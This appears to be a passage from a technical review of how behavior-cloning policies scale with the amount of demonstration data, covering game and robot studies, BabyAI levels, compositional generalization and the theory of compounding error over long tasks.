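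The best NetHack policy scored 7,784, against 4,504 for the best earlier method that learned only from recordings. AutoAscend averages about 17,000, and the fitted curve levels off well below that. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that missing information explains part of the gap. AutoAscend keeps track of the whole game, and the policy's loss fell noticeably as it was allowed to look back over more steps, up to 4,096. Adding the player's inventory to the observation lowered the loss further. Earlier work had commonly left out the inventory, which more demonstrations would not have supplied.

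### Later studies of games

Pearce and colleagues replaced the scripted expert with people, using 8.6 years of recorded play from *Bleeding Edge*, a four-against-four combat game. They fed each image to the network as either 540 tokens or a single vector. With tokens, the best number of samples grew as the computing budget raised to the power 0.68. With the single vector, the exponent was 0.34 by their preferred fitting method and 0.53 by the method they had used for the tokens. So the network and the fitting method both change the exponent, even for the same game and players. They measured only prediction loss and did not test how well the policies played.

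Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, come closer to isolating data. They trained four model sizes on 6%, 12%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 7,000 hours of human play in many 3D games, and let each run continue until it stopped improving. For their largest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, the loss on unseen play followed a power law with a floor:

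$$L(D) = 1.111 + \left(\frac{17}{D}\right)^{0.2336}$$

D is the number of video frames, and the loss measures how well the model predicts key presses, where 1 means perfect prediction. The formula gives a loss of about 1.146 for the smallest dataset and 1.129 for the largest. Halving the remaining gap between the loss and its floor would take 19 times more data. Part of the floor probably comes from the players' own unpredictability, which a policy does not need to copy to play well.

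Policies trained on more data also relied more on the screen images, although the smallest dataset did not fit this trend. Because players hold keys down for many frames, a policy can predict most actions by repeating the last one, without using the screen. To measure reliance on the images, Yue and colleagues swapped some frames for images from other scenes and checked how much the predictions changed. They tested actual play only for models trained on the full dataset, so their results don't show how playing strength changes with the amount of data.

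### Thresholds that come from the measure

Prediction loss can fall smoothly while the success rate appears to jump. Suppose a task has H steps, the policy gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake makes the attempt fail. The success rate is then p^H. The next table assumes that the error rate per step, 1 − p, is 10% with 100 demonstrations and falls as a power law with exponent 0.5 as the number of demonstrations grows.

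| Demonstrations | Error per step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 50 steps | Success on 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 59% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

On the 50-step task, the policy seems to learn nothing at first and then improves quickly, although its error per step follows a single power law throughout. Once success is high, the failure rate is close to the error per step times the number of steps, H, so it follows a power law with the same exponent. Fitting a power law to the part of the curve where success is still low gives the wrong exponent.

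Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same model to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate drops to s:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a 50% success rate, H is about 69 steps if p is 99% and 693 if p is 99.9%. The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of error, that errors are independent and that the policy never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues tested language models on a running sum, in which the model looked up and added one number per turn. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of those tested without step-by-step reasoning fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy declined as the task went on, and inserting mistakes into a model's earlier answers made its later ones worse. This resembles compounding error in a robot, but a robot that can retry a missed grasp does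 better than the formula predicts. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, calls independent errors a useful null model, not a confirmed law.

A pass-or-fail cutoff can create a threshold even when a task has only one step. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, notes that an exponential learning curve becomes S-shaped when the experimenter sets an error limit and scores each attempt as right or wrong. For example, if a hole tolerates 2 mm of misalignment, a policy's typical misalignment could shrink from 8 mm to 4 mm without any peg going in. Other measures can be easier to extrapolate. In two games, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found Elo ratings, which express relative playing strength, much more predictable than average scores.

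Some thresholds remain even under a smoother measure. Schaeffer and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), attribute apparent jumps in language models' abilities to the choice of nonlinear or discontinuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests this on multiple-choice exams by replacing right-or-wrong scores with the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve only after the model's general prediction loss had fallen below a certain point.

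Scoring the steps separately helps tell the two cases apart. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) describes 19 language models whose final answers were almost all wrong below a certain amount of training computation and improved suddenly above it. A line fitted to the weaker models correctly predicted the stronger ones' accuracy at every intermediate step and failed only at the last, a simple division. The paper suggests accumulated error as the explanation. In Zhao and colleagues' cable-tie task, the policy completed the three stages in 92%, 43% and 50% of the rollouts that reached them. It could complete every stage some of the time, so the low overall rate comes largely from multiplying the three rates together. If one stage stayed at zero while the others improved, the policy would more likely be missing something it needs, such as memory, a necessary observation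 or, as in one precision task, a large enough network.

### Why curves level off

A perfect copy of an expert who fails 10% of the time will also fail about 10% of the time, so behavior cloning should plateau near the expert's success rate. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) reports such a plateau in a simulated table game where each player moves a peg to hit a ball. Performance stayed flat from 80,000 to 5 million time steps of training data, about 0.015 goals per episode below the expert. The policy trained on the most data imitated the expert more closely, making more contact with the ball, but its score had little room to improve. The small network, with two layers of 64 units, may also have limited performance.

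Less skilled experts do not always lower the ceiling on success, because sometimes the policy can make up the difference with more of their demonstrations. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, returned to the nut-and-rod task and found that the policy needed 1.55 times as many demonstrations from the two weaker operators to reach the same success rate. If that ratio held at every target success rate, using the weaker operators would change the constant b in the power law but not the exponent.

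Repetitive demonstrations cause success rates to level off far below the expert's. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, adding demonstrations in the same rooms with the same objects soon stopped helping the policy in new rooms with new objects. Demonstrations can also be less visibly repetitive, because they contain few recoveries from mistakes. In *PAC-ACT* (2026), the success rates of ACT policies on precise contact tasks rose more and more slowly as demonstrations were added. With 800 demonstrations, the policies succeeded 60% of the time on one task and 51.2% on another. Further training by reinforcement learning raised these rates to 100% and 98.2%, so neither the tasks nor the robot explained the lower rates.

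Simulated driving shows the same contrast. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), behavior cloning nearly stopped improving after about 20,000 recorded scenes, while a policy trained by reinforcement learning on at most 10,000 scenes had far fewer collisions. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports that adding different recordings also helped, with 200 billion tokens of data from other games raising success in Minecraft from 42% to 65%.

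### Why so many curves are power laws

One explanation starts from rare situations. Suppose a policy can handle a situation only if its demonstrations contained it, and situation k comes up with probability p_k. In Novikov's simplest model, the failure rate after N demonstrations of one situation each is the chance of meeting something new:

$$f(N) = \sum_k p_k (1 - p_k)^N$$

With 100 equally common situations, the failure rate falls exponentially as demonstrations are added. Reaching 99% success takes about 460 demonstrations, and each further halving of the failure rate takes only 69 more. The curve is different if some situations are much rarer than others, with the probability p_k of the k-th most common situation proportional to k^−(1+α). After N demonstrations, the policy has probably met the situations with a probability above 1/N. The total probability of the rest shrinks as a power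 law, N^(−α/(1+α)). An α of 1 gives an exponent of 0.5, and an α of 1/9, which puts far more of the probability in rare situations, gives 0.1. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) develops a similar theory in which a network learns discrete skills that differ in how often they are useful.

Novikov's model leaves out generalization. A policy that has seen a peg in two positions can often manage the positions between them, and a second theory builds on this kind of interpolation. If inputs vary in d independent ways, halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes 2^d times as many examples. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derive an exponent of about 4/d for how loss falls as the network grows, and *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extends the argument to the amount of data. The exponent would be 0.5 with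 eight dimensions and 0.1 with forty.

Xu and colleagues' peg results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of this theory. Tightening the clearance does not add a dimension, yet their fitted exponents range from 0.72 to 0.06. However, the theory is about prediction loss, and a success rate with a strict cutoff may have a different exponent.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives both theories as special cases of a single model of the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), however, found that transformers trained to predict random walks on graphs showed power laws even when the data had no power-law structure. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) makes the most exact prediction so far, for language. It calculates the data exponent from two measurable properties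 of text, without fitting any parameters, and the result closely matches the learning curves of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on two datasets.

The experiments behind these theories used language models, image classifiers and artificial problems, and none tested an exponent on behavior cloning. The nearest test involves AlphaZero, a system that learns board games by playing itself. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) finds that the frequency of board positions in Connect Four and Pentago follows a power law. Making the choice of moves more or less random changes both this law and the one relating playing strength to network size. However, the study varied the size of the network but not the amount of data.

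## Tasks that combine more skills

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues designed BabyAI to measure how much data an agent needs as its instructions become more complex. The agent moves around a grid of rooms with balls, boxes, keys and doors in six colors. It sees only the seven-by-seven square of tiles in front of it, and walls and closed doors block its view. On larger maps, it therefore has to explore and remember what it has found.

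The team built 19 levels from a list of 13 competencies. Five concern movement: crossing a room, ignoring grey boxes, ignoring distracting objects of any kind, finding a way through a maze of nine rooms, and moving obstacles aside. Two concern locked doors: unlocking one when told to, and realising that one needs unlocking when the instruction doesn't mention it. The other six concern language: "go to", "open", "pick up" and "put next to" instructions, descriptions of where an object is (such as "behind you"), and sequences of commands. The instructions come from a small grammar based on English, which can generate 2.48 × 10^19 of them.

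The expert is a script that keeps a stack of subgoals. If a locked door blocks the way to a ball, the script puts finding the key on top of the stack, completes that subgoal, and then returns to the ball. It uses only the parts of the map it has already seen, so a learner with a good memory could in principle work out the same actions. Unlike the learner, the script receives each instruction already parsed.

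### Six levels with measured requirements

The team estimated data requirements for only six of the simpler levels. The target is 99% success, the ranges are 99% intervals, and the last two columns are in thousands.

| Level | Mission | Competencies | Steps per demonstration | Demonstrations needed | Reinforcement learning episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBallGrey | Go to the red ball among grey boxes | 2 | 5.8 | 8.4–12.4 | 15.9–17.4 |
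| GoToRedBall | The same, among objects of any type and color | 3 | 5.4 | 50–62 | 261–334 |
| GoToLocal | Go to whichever object the instruction names | 4 | 5.0 | 149–193 | 903–1,114 |
| PickupLoc | Pick up an object, sometimes described by its location | 5 | 6.1 | 204–241 | 1,447–1,643 |
| PutNextLocal | Put one object next to another | 4 | 12.4 | 245–323 | 2,186–2,727 |
| GoTo | Go to a named object somewhere in nine rooms | 5 | 56.8 | 341–409 | 816–1,964 |

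Each level in the sequence GoToRedBallGrey, GoToRedBall, GoToLocal and GoTo requires one more competency than the last. GoToRedBall adds varied distractors, GoToLocal adds instructions that name different targets, and GoTo adds the maze. PickupLoc and PutNextLocal also build on GoToRedBall, but they replace "go to" with other kinds of instruction.

GoToLocal needs 12 to 23 times as many demonstrations as GoToRedBallGrey, although its demonstrations are slightly shorter, so length cannot explain the increase. Varied distractors multiply the number needed by 4 to 7, and instructions with different targets multiply it by a further 2.4 to 3.9. On GoToRedBall the agent can ignore the instruction, because the target is always the red ball. On GoToLocal the target can be any of up to 18 combinations of type and color. If each combination took as many demonstrations as the red ball, GoToLocal would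 need about a million. It needs less than a fifth of that, so the network must be reusing much of what it learns about one target for the others.

GoTo's demonstrations are 11 times as long as GoToLocal's, but it needs only 1.8 to 2.8 times as many. In these experiments, distractors and language raised the number of demonstrations needed more than the maze did. This comparison favors GoTo in two ways. First, its longer demonstrations give the learner more steps to learn from, and GoTo needs 20 to 31 times as many steps in total. Second, according to Hui and colleagues, the original agent used a larger network on the multi-room levels, with 2,048 memory units instead of 128. The smaller network might have needed many more demonstrations on GoTo.

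The order of difficulty also depends on how the agent learns. Behavior cloning needed the most data on GoTo, while reinforcement learning needed the most on PutNextLocal. Reinforcement learning took at most about twice as many episodes as behavior cloning took demonstrations on GoToRedBallGrey, but 7 to 11 times as many on PutNextLocal. A reinforcement learner is less likely to complete a mission by chance and earn a reward when it must pick up one object and carry it to another.

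### Why the six levels do not give a law

From GoToRedBallGrey to GoTo, the midpoints of the intervals are about 10,000, 56,000, 171,000 and 375,000 demonstrations for two, three, four and five competencies. A power law through the first and last points, with the data requirement growing as the number of competencies to the power 3.9, comes within 10% of the other two. An exponential through the same endpoints, which multiplies the requirement by 3.3 for each added competency, is about a third too low at the two middle points. The curves diverge widely when extrapolated to a level with all thirteen competencies, where the power law gives 16 million demonstrations and the exponential gives 5 billion.

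The power law fits better, but there is little reason to trust it. GoToLocal and PutNextLocal both require four competencies, yet their intervals for the number of demonstrations needed do not overlap. PickupLoc requires five competencies but needs less data than PutNextLocal. The competencies differ in how much difficulty they add, and Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues call their definitions informal. "Ignoring distractors" covers one change to the room, while "maze" makes the map nine times larger, hides most of it from view and makes the task eleven times longer.

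The order of the additions may matter too. Adding the maze roughly doubled the number of demonstrations needed by an agent that also had to cope with distractors and varied instructions. It could have a larger or smaller effect on an agent that only had to reach a red ball. Testing this would require adding the maze to several sets of competencies while keeping the network the same. BabyAI includes 19 of the 8,192 possible sets and measured data requirements for six of them.

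### The harder levels with one million demonstrations

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues also compared success rates on every level, using one million demonstrations for each. Success rates exceeded 99% on all the single-room levels. Among the multi-room levels, the rate was 97.3% on Synth, which mixes four kinds of instruction; 87.7% on SynthSeq, which adds location descriptions and sequences of commands; and 77% on BossLevel, which requires all thirteen competencies.

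The team observed that levels with longer demonstrations tend to be harder. There are large exceptions. Demonstrations for PutNext, the multi-room version of PutNextLocal, average 90 steps, and the policy succeeded 98.8% of the time. BossLevel demonstrations average 84 steps, but the policy failed about 19 times as often. In GoToObjMaze, the agent must find the only object in the nine rooms, which takes 71 steps on average, and the policy succeeded 99.9% of the time.

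Two years later, Hui and colleagues raised success on BossLevel from 77% to 90.4% with the same number of demonstrations. They removed an early pooling step that merged information from neighbouring tiles, and added connections that carry information past some of the network's layers. They also had the agent learn a separate list of 128 values for each possible object type, color and door state (open, closed or locked). The original agent had received each of these as a single number.

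The improvement on BossLevel is too large to be chance in the 512 test episodes, but the 90.4% comes from a single training run. On the simpler levels, Hui and colleagues trained ten policies for each setting and tested the changes in stages. With 5,000 demonstrations on GoToRedBall, the new agent improved by 9.7 points, of which 1.7 came from the network changes and 8 from the new input encoding. The original agent had needed several times more data for GoToRedBall than for GoToRedBallGrey, but the new one passed 99% on both with 5,000 demonstrations. Much of the extra data that learning to ignore distractors seemed to require was therefore due to the original agent's input encoding.

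On PutNextLocal, the changes made the agent worse with 10,000 demonstrations (24.9% against 39.1% for the original) but better with 100,000 (99.5% against 93.9%). With 100,000 demonstrations, PutNextLocal was harder than PickupLoc for the original agent but easier for the new one.

With one million demonstrations, the new agent passed 99% on 15 of the 19 levels. The other four are exactly the levels that require sequences of commands or unlocking a door that the instruction doesn't mention:

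| Level | Competencies | Steps per demonstration | Original agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth | 10 | 50 | 97.3% | 100% |
| SynthLoc | 11 | 48 | 97.9% | 100% |
| GoToSeq | 6 | 73 | 95.4% | 96.7% |
| SynthSeq | 12 | 82 | 87.7% | 93.9% |
| GoToImpUnlock | 6 | 110 | 87.2% | 84.0% |
| BossLevel | 13 | 84 | 77.0% | 90.4% |

So the agent mastered a level with eleven competencies but failed 16% of the time on GoToImpUnlock, which has six. In GoToImpUnlock, the agent must go to an object that may be behind a locked door, but the instruction doesn't mention the door. The agent has to infer this, find the right key and come back. The level also has the longest demonstrations, which probably adds to the difficulty, but the new agent reached 99.6% on PutNext's 90-step missions. The small decline on GoToImpUnlock could be due to chance, given 512 episodes. The agent succeeds more often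 on BossLevel, which includes the same problem, probably because only some of its missions involve an unmentioned locked door.

### Later agents on the same levels

Later work reports needing far fewer demonstrations on some of these levels. In *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making*, Li, Puig and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model pretrained on web text, on 100 to 10,000 demonstrations. They gave it the grid, the instruction and past actions as text. They also retrained the standard BabyAI agent for comparison.

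| Level | Requirement measured in 2018 | Smallest dataset with which GPT-2 reached 99% | Standard agent with 10,000, Li and colleagues | Best agent with 10,000, Hui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | 50,000–62,000 | 500 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| GoToLocal | 149,000–193,000 | 1,000 | 99.8% | 94.2% |
| PickupLoc | 204,000–241,000 | 1,000 | 99.8% | 74.9% |
| PutNextLocal | 245,000–323,000 | 10,000 | 97.7% | 39.1% |

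On the first three levels, the requirement is at least a hundred times smaller than in 2018. The language model cannot explain the whole reduction, because the standard agent also did much better in Li and colleagues' experiments than in Hui and colleagues'. Some difference in the data, training or testing must explain that gap, so the numbers from the two papers are not directly comparable. GoToRedBall is still the easiest of the four levels and PutNextLocal the hardest.

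In *Think Before You Act*, Mezghani, Bojanowski and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to write its next subgoal before acting. They took the subgoals from the script's internal stack and added them to the demonstrations as captions. With one million demonstrations, captions raised success on BossLevel from 73.6% to 85.2%. They made almost no difference on PutNextLocal, and success on Synth was slightly lower with them (96.4% against 97.9%). This fits Hui and colleagues' results, where the remaining failures came from missions that require the agent to track several subgoals.

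The same experiments show that measurements on BossLevel can be unstable. Without captions, the standard error over three training runs was 8 percentage points. Changing how the transformer's input order was encoded lowered average success from 73.6% to 57.8%, with the same data and almost the same network.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave BabyAI's source code to a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra and asked it to write a program to play the game. Without any demonstrations, the agent's programs succeeded in every test episode on six levels, including BossLevel. The programs received the same observations during play as the learned policies. When the agent also had the full demonstration dataset, success on BossLevel was slightly lower, at 95.7%.

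The agent could read the rules that a behavior cloning policy has to infer from examples, so this is not imitation learning. But the agent may not have needed the source code, because it also reached 100% without it on four other tasks in the grid world that BabyAI uses, by testing and revising its programs. A data requirement measured for a network trained from scratch therefore also reflects the network's lack of prior knowledge.

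Zhang and colleagues also trained behavior cloning policies on the full demonstration dataset. These succeeded 94% of the time on GoToRedBall, 31% on BossLevel and 12% on PutNextLocal. At a target of 30% success, BossLevel would therefore count as easier than PutNextLocal, even though it involves thirteen competencies and PutNextLocal involves four. This is probably because some BossLevel missions only require the agent to go to an object, while every PutNextLocal mission requires it to carry one.

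### Skills in new combinations

Even a few skills can combine into more tasks than anyone could demonstrate. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how many of these combinations a policy needs in training. Their simulated arm puts one of four objects into one of four containers, which gives 16 tasks. A longer version adds pressing one of four buttons, which gives 64. They trained policies on subsets of the tasks and tested them on the rest. Every object, container and button appeared in training at least once, and they kept the total number of demonstrations fixed as they varied the number of training tasks.

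Adding the button quadrupled the number of combinations, from 16 to 64, but only doubled the number of training tasks needed before success stopped improving, from about 8 to about 16. With fewer training tasks, success dropped steeply. On the longer, 64-combination version, success on unseen combinations was 0.8% after training on 4 tasks, 24% after 8 and 82% after 16.

A policy was more likely to succeed on a new combination if it had already seen the object with that container, the object with that button, and the container with that button. Sixteen of the 64 tasks, if chosen well, include every such pair exactly once. A policy trained on those 16 succeeded 78.2% of the time on the other 48, compared with 78.6% overall for a policy trained on all 64.

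If seeing every pair is enough, the number of training tasks can grow much more slowly than the number of combinations. With m options for each of n parts, there are m^n combinations, but as few as m² tasks can cover every pair. For example, five parts with four options each make 1,024 combinations, but 16 tasks can cover all the pairs. Wang and colleagues caution that longer tasks may require groups of three or more parts to appear together. Covering every group of three would take at least m³ tasks, or 64 in this example.

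They also asked whether the failures came from missing skills. They trained a policy on just four tasks, in which each object always went with the same container and button. It did well on those four but succeeded only 0.4% of the time on the other 60. They then trained it briefly on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, and success on the 60 rose to 54.7%. A policy trained from scratch on the same amount of data did much worse. The first policy had apparently learned the movements from the four tasks, but not which part of the instruction should determine each one.

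Pairs matter even more when one part of a task depends on another. In a third task, the arm had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction named only the second container, so the policy had to keep that container free while placing the first object. When Wang and colleagues trained on fewer pairings of the first object with the second container, without changing the number of training tasks, the policy used the wrong container more often. A policy given only the current part of the instruction could not learn the rule at all, because the part about the first object did not specify which container to avoid.

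Even when the demonstrations cover the right combinations, a policy needs enough demonstrations of each. A policy trained on 30 human demonstrations of each of nine tasks did no worse on 18 new combinations (13.0% success) than on the original nine tasks (11.7%), but both rates were low.

Performance on new combinations can also level off at a low level, even with more demonstrations. Li and colleagues tested this in VirtualHome, a simulated home where the agent does household chores. The GPT-2 policy's success rate on goals that combined familiar items in new ways rose from 26.8% with 1,000 demonstrations to 58.2% with 10,000, and stayed at 58.2% with 20,000. On familiar kinds of goals, the policy trained on 20,000 demonstrations reached 87.6%.

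*LocoManiLab* (2026), a set of tests for humanoid robots, found a similar difference between single-skill and combined tasks. For GR00T N1.7, a large pretrained robot policy, average success on combined tasks levelled off between 30 and 50 demonstrations per task, while success on single-skill tasks kept rising. With one of the robot's controllers, going from 50 to 100 demonstrations improved another policy, π0.5, on single-skill tasks but slightly lowered its success on combined ones. Each policy had 100 test episodes, so a decline this small could be due to chance.

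Large robot datasets have grown roughly in proportion to the number of tasks. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025) reports that three earlier systems, covering between 38 and 744 tasks, averaged 175 to 250 demonstrations per task. The teams may have collected more demonstrations than the tasks required. When tasks share parts, a few well-chosen demonstrations can be enough for many of them. In *Missing Bridges* (2026), Jacobson, Qureshi and Xue let a simulated arm request demonstrations that would connect behaviors it already had. The arm could already solve 42 of 72 retrieval tasks, and three demonstrations totaling five steps were enough for it to solve the other 30.

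## Longer tasks

BabyAI could not isolate the effect of task length. A longer task gives the policy more chances to make a mistake, but each demonstration also contains more steps to learn from. Theorists have studied how these effects balance since 2010. Their answers range from no growth in the number of demonstrations needed to exponential growth, depending on what they assume about the task, the expert and the learner.

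### Why the shortfall can grow with the square of the horizon

Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert at a fraction ε of the steps in the expert's own runs. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the policy would make about εH of them in a run of H steps. But Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the reward the policy loses compared with the expert can grow as εH².

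*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. The policy makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). In the worst case it is lost from then on, and forfeits one unit of reward for each of the H − t + 1 steps that remain. When εH is small, the expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon (1-\varepsilon)^{t-1} (H - t + 1) \approx \frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}$$

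One factor of H comes from the number of steps where the policy can make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake spoils. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the policy loses 4.9 steps' worth of reward on a 100-step task and 18.8 on a 200-step task. The loss can't exceed H, so its growth slows once most runs contain a mistake.

Some tasks do behave this badly. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a policy predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. For example, a policy might track whether a light is on by using its own last answer. One error makes every later answer wrong until a second error cancels it. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the policy gives an average of one wrong answer if it always receives the correct previous answer, and about 29 if it uses its own.

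The number of demonstrations needed depends on how quickly ε shrinks as demonstrations are added. For a task with S possible states, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* bounds the error of behavior cloning by S/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The shortfall is then at most about SH²/n, so a task ten times as long could need 100 times as many demonstrations to keep the shortfall constant. If only success or failure counts, a mistake adds at most one unit to the shortfall however early it comes, and the same reasoning gives a number of demonstrations that grows linearly with task length.

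### DAgger and recoverable mistakes

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to stop one mistake from spoiling the rest of the run. It starts with a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations. That policy then controls the system, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the action they would have taken. The algorithm adds these labelled states to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. If a gripper tends to drift to the left, the data will soon contain the expert's corrections for that drift. The expert can share control in early rounds, because a poor policy visits many states that a better one would avoid, but giving the policy full control after the first round often works best in practice.

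The guarantee depends on how much damage one wrong action can do. Let u be the largest amount that a single wrong action adds to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and let ε now be the policy's error rate in the states it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues start from a run controlled entirely by the expert and hand over one more step to the policy at a time. Each of the H handovers costs at most uε on average, so

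$$\text{shortfall} \le u\,\varepsilon\,H$$

If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the shortfall grows linearly with the horizon H. If a mistake can't be undone, such as dropping a glass, u can be as large as H, and the bound is again quadratic in H.

Even when the shortfall grows linearly, the expert's work may grow faster. With unlimited data in each round, the guarantee requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH. With only a few runs per round, the version that Ross and colleagues prove requires a number proportional to u²H², although they expect that a finer analysis could lower it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* also shows that no method of querying the expert improves on behavior cloning in the worst case.

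These comparisons measure data in whole runs. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) instead counts each labelled state, and proves that a version of DAgger that labels one state per round can then beat behavior cloning if mistakes are easy to recover from. So which method does better depends on the unit of data here as well.

### When the horizon drops out

Foster and colleagues showed that plain behavior cloning can avoid the quadratic growth without further help from the expert. They analysed whole runs instead of adding up the errors at each step.

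The method uses the logarithmic loss, the usual choice for policies that output probabilities. The total loss over a demonstration is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the entire action sequence, so minimising it selects the policy under which the complete demonstrations are most probable. Each of the n demonstrations is one independent example of a complete run, whatever its length. Standard statistical results then bound the difference between the policy's runs and the expert's by a quantity proportional to log K / n, where K is the number of candidate policies.

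The next step deals with compounding error. If the expert is deterministic, a run controlled by the policy and a run controlled by the expert follow the same course until the first disagreement. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whether we measure it in the expert's states or in the policy's. A run without a disagreement earns the expert's reward, and any other run loses at most R, the largest possible total reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives

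$$\text{shortfall} \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{n}$$

The formula does not include H, so the number of demonstrations is the same whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000. With R = 1, a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, about 2,800 demonstrations are enough to train a policy whose success rate is within five percentage points of the expert's. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so the bound is more useful for showing how the number of demonstrations needed grows than for calculating that number.

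How quickly the number of demonstrations grows with task length depends on how the task gives rewards and on whether one policy handles every step. The table below shows Foster and colleagues' main bounds for a deterministic expert, without constants. In the last column, k is the largest number of candidates for any single step.

| Reward | One policy shared across steps | A separate policy for each step |
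|---|---|---|
| Total capped at R, whatever the length | R log K / n (no growth in demonstrations) | HR log k / n (linear growth) |
| Up to 1 per step, so R = H | H log K / n (linear growth) | H² log k / n (quadratic growth) |

A learner that uses a separate policy for each step chooses among up to k^H combinations. The logarithm of that number is H log k, which gives the last column its extra factor of H. The quadratic result was therefore correct for tasks with rewards and a separate policy at every step, but most modern policies use one network for all steps.

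When the steps share a policy, no algorithm, including DAgger, can beat linear growth across all tasks with rewards at every step, even when mistakes are recoverable. DAgger can still help on particular tasks. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is a complicated random choice, but its response to any first action is simple. Behavior cloning has to learn the complicated choice, whereas DAgger can choose badly at first and learn the correction.

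### What the result assumes

A task scored by success or failure meets the assumption of a fixed total reward, and a single neural network meets that of a shared policy. The assumptions about the expert are harder to meet.

If the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall can shrink as 1/√n instead of 1/n. For success-or-failure tasks, the number of demonstrations needed still doesn't depend on the horizon. With rewards at every step, that number can grow quadratically with the horizon even with a shared policy, but it grows only linearly if no single action changes the expected reward by much. Human demonstrators vary their actions, but this may matter little on common benchmarks. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that in standard robot simulations, demonstrations rarely contained several distinct valid actions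 for the same situation, and policies that predict a single action remained competitive.

An expert's occasional mistakes are a bigger problem when the policy has to do better than its demonstrations. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting where noise replaces the expert's intended action with probability η at each step, and the learner has to match the expert without this noise. The number of demonstrations needed then grows as (1−η)^(−H), where H is the number of steps in the task, even if the learner knows exactly how the noise works. With η at 1%, the noise multiplies the requirement by about 3 for a 100-step task, 150 for 500 steps and 23,000 for 1,000 steps. If the learner can instead query the noisy expert in the states it reaches itself, the proven requirement grows only with H².

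The set of candidate policies must also include the expert. For example, a robot policy that receives only the latest camera frame cannot represent a person who remembers what happened earlier. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that if no candidate matches the expert, the error can again grow with the horizon, even with the logarithmic loss. Foster and colleagues find that their guarantee still holds if some candidate's complete runs are close enough in distribution to the expert's, but closeness at the average step is not enough.

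The choice of loss matters most when training is imperfect. Counting mismatched actions gives the same horizon-free bound if the candidate policies are deterministic and the chosen one reproduces every demonstrated action. But if training leaves a small average error per step, the resulting shortfall can be multiplied by H. With the logarithmic loss, a small training error over whole demonstrations adds only a proportionally small shortfall. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) measures the distance between the policy's runs and the expert's with Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, and proves that the estimation error must grow linearly with H under this measure.

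### Experiments that change only the length

Foster and colleagues tested their theory on two tasks that they could lengthen without changing the behavior to be learned. In Walker2d, the network moves the joints of a simulated stick figure to make it walk to the right. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the player shoots enemies. For each task, they took an expert network trained by reinforcement learning, made it deterministic, and trained a new network of the same design to copy it. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average reward was 1 at every horizon.

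For a given number of demonstrations, the shortfall was about the same at every horizon in Walker2d and slightly smaller for longer runs in BeamRider. Foster and colleagues suspect that this is because a 500-step demonstration contains ten times as many examples as a 50-step one. The experiment favors long tasks because a walking figure repeats the same movements, so every additional step is more practice. The results for small datasets are noisier, because the team tested each policy in only as many rollouts as there were demonstrations in its training data.

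Two other tasks gave less favorable results. The shortfall rose slightly with the horizon in a driving game, where a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles, and clearly in a language task, where a small transformer had to close a series of brackets in the correct order. Longer bracket sequences also require a more complicated expert, because there is more to keep track of. The team used the product of the sizes of the expert network's weight matrices as a rough measure of this complexity. The logarithm of the product rose much more with length in the bracket task than in the driving game. This is consistent with the theory, in which log K can grow even when H has no direct effect. It also means that a longer task avoids a larger shortfall only if the additional steps don't require a more complicated expert.

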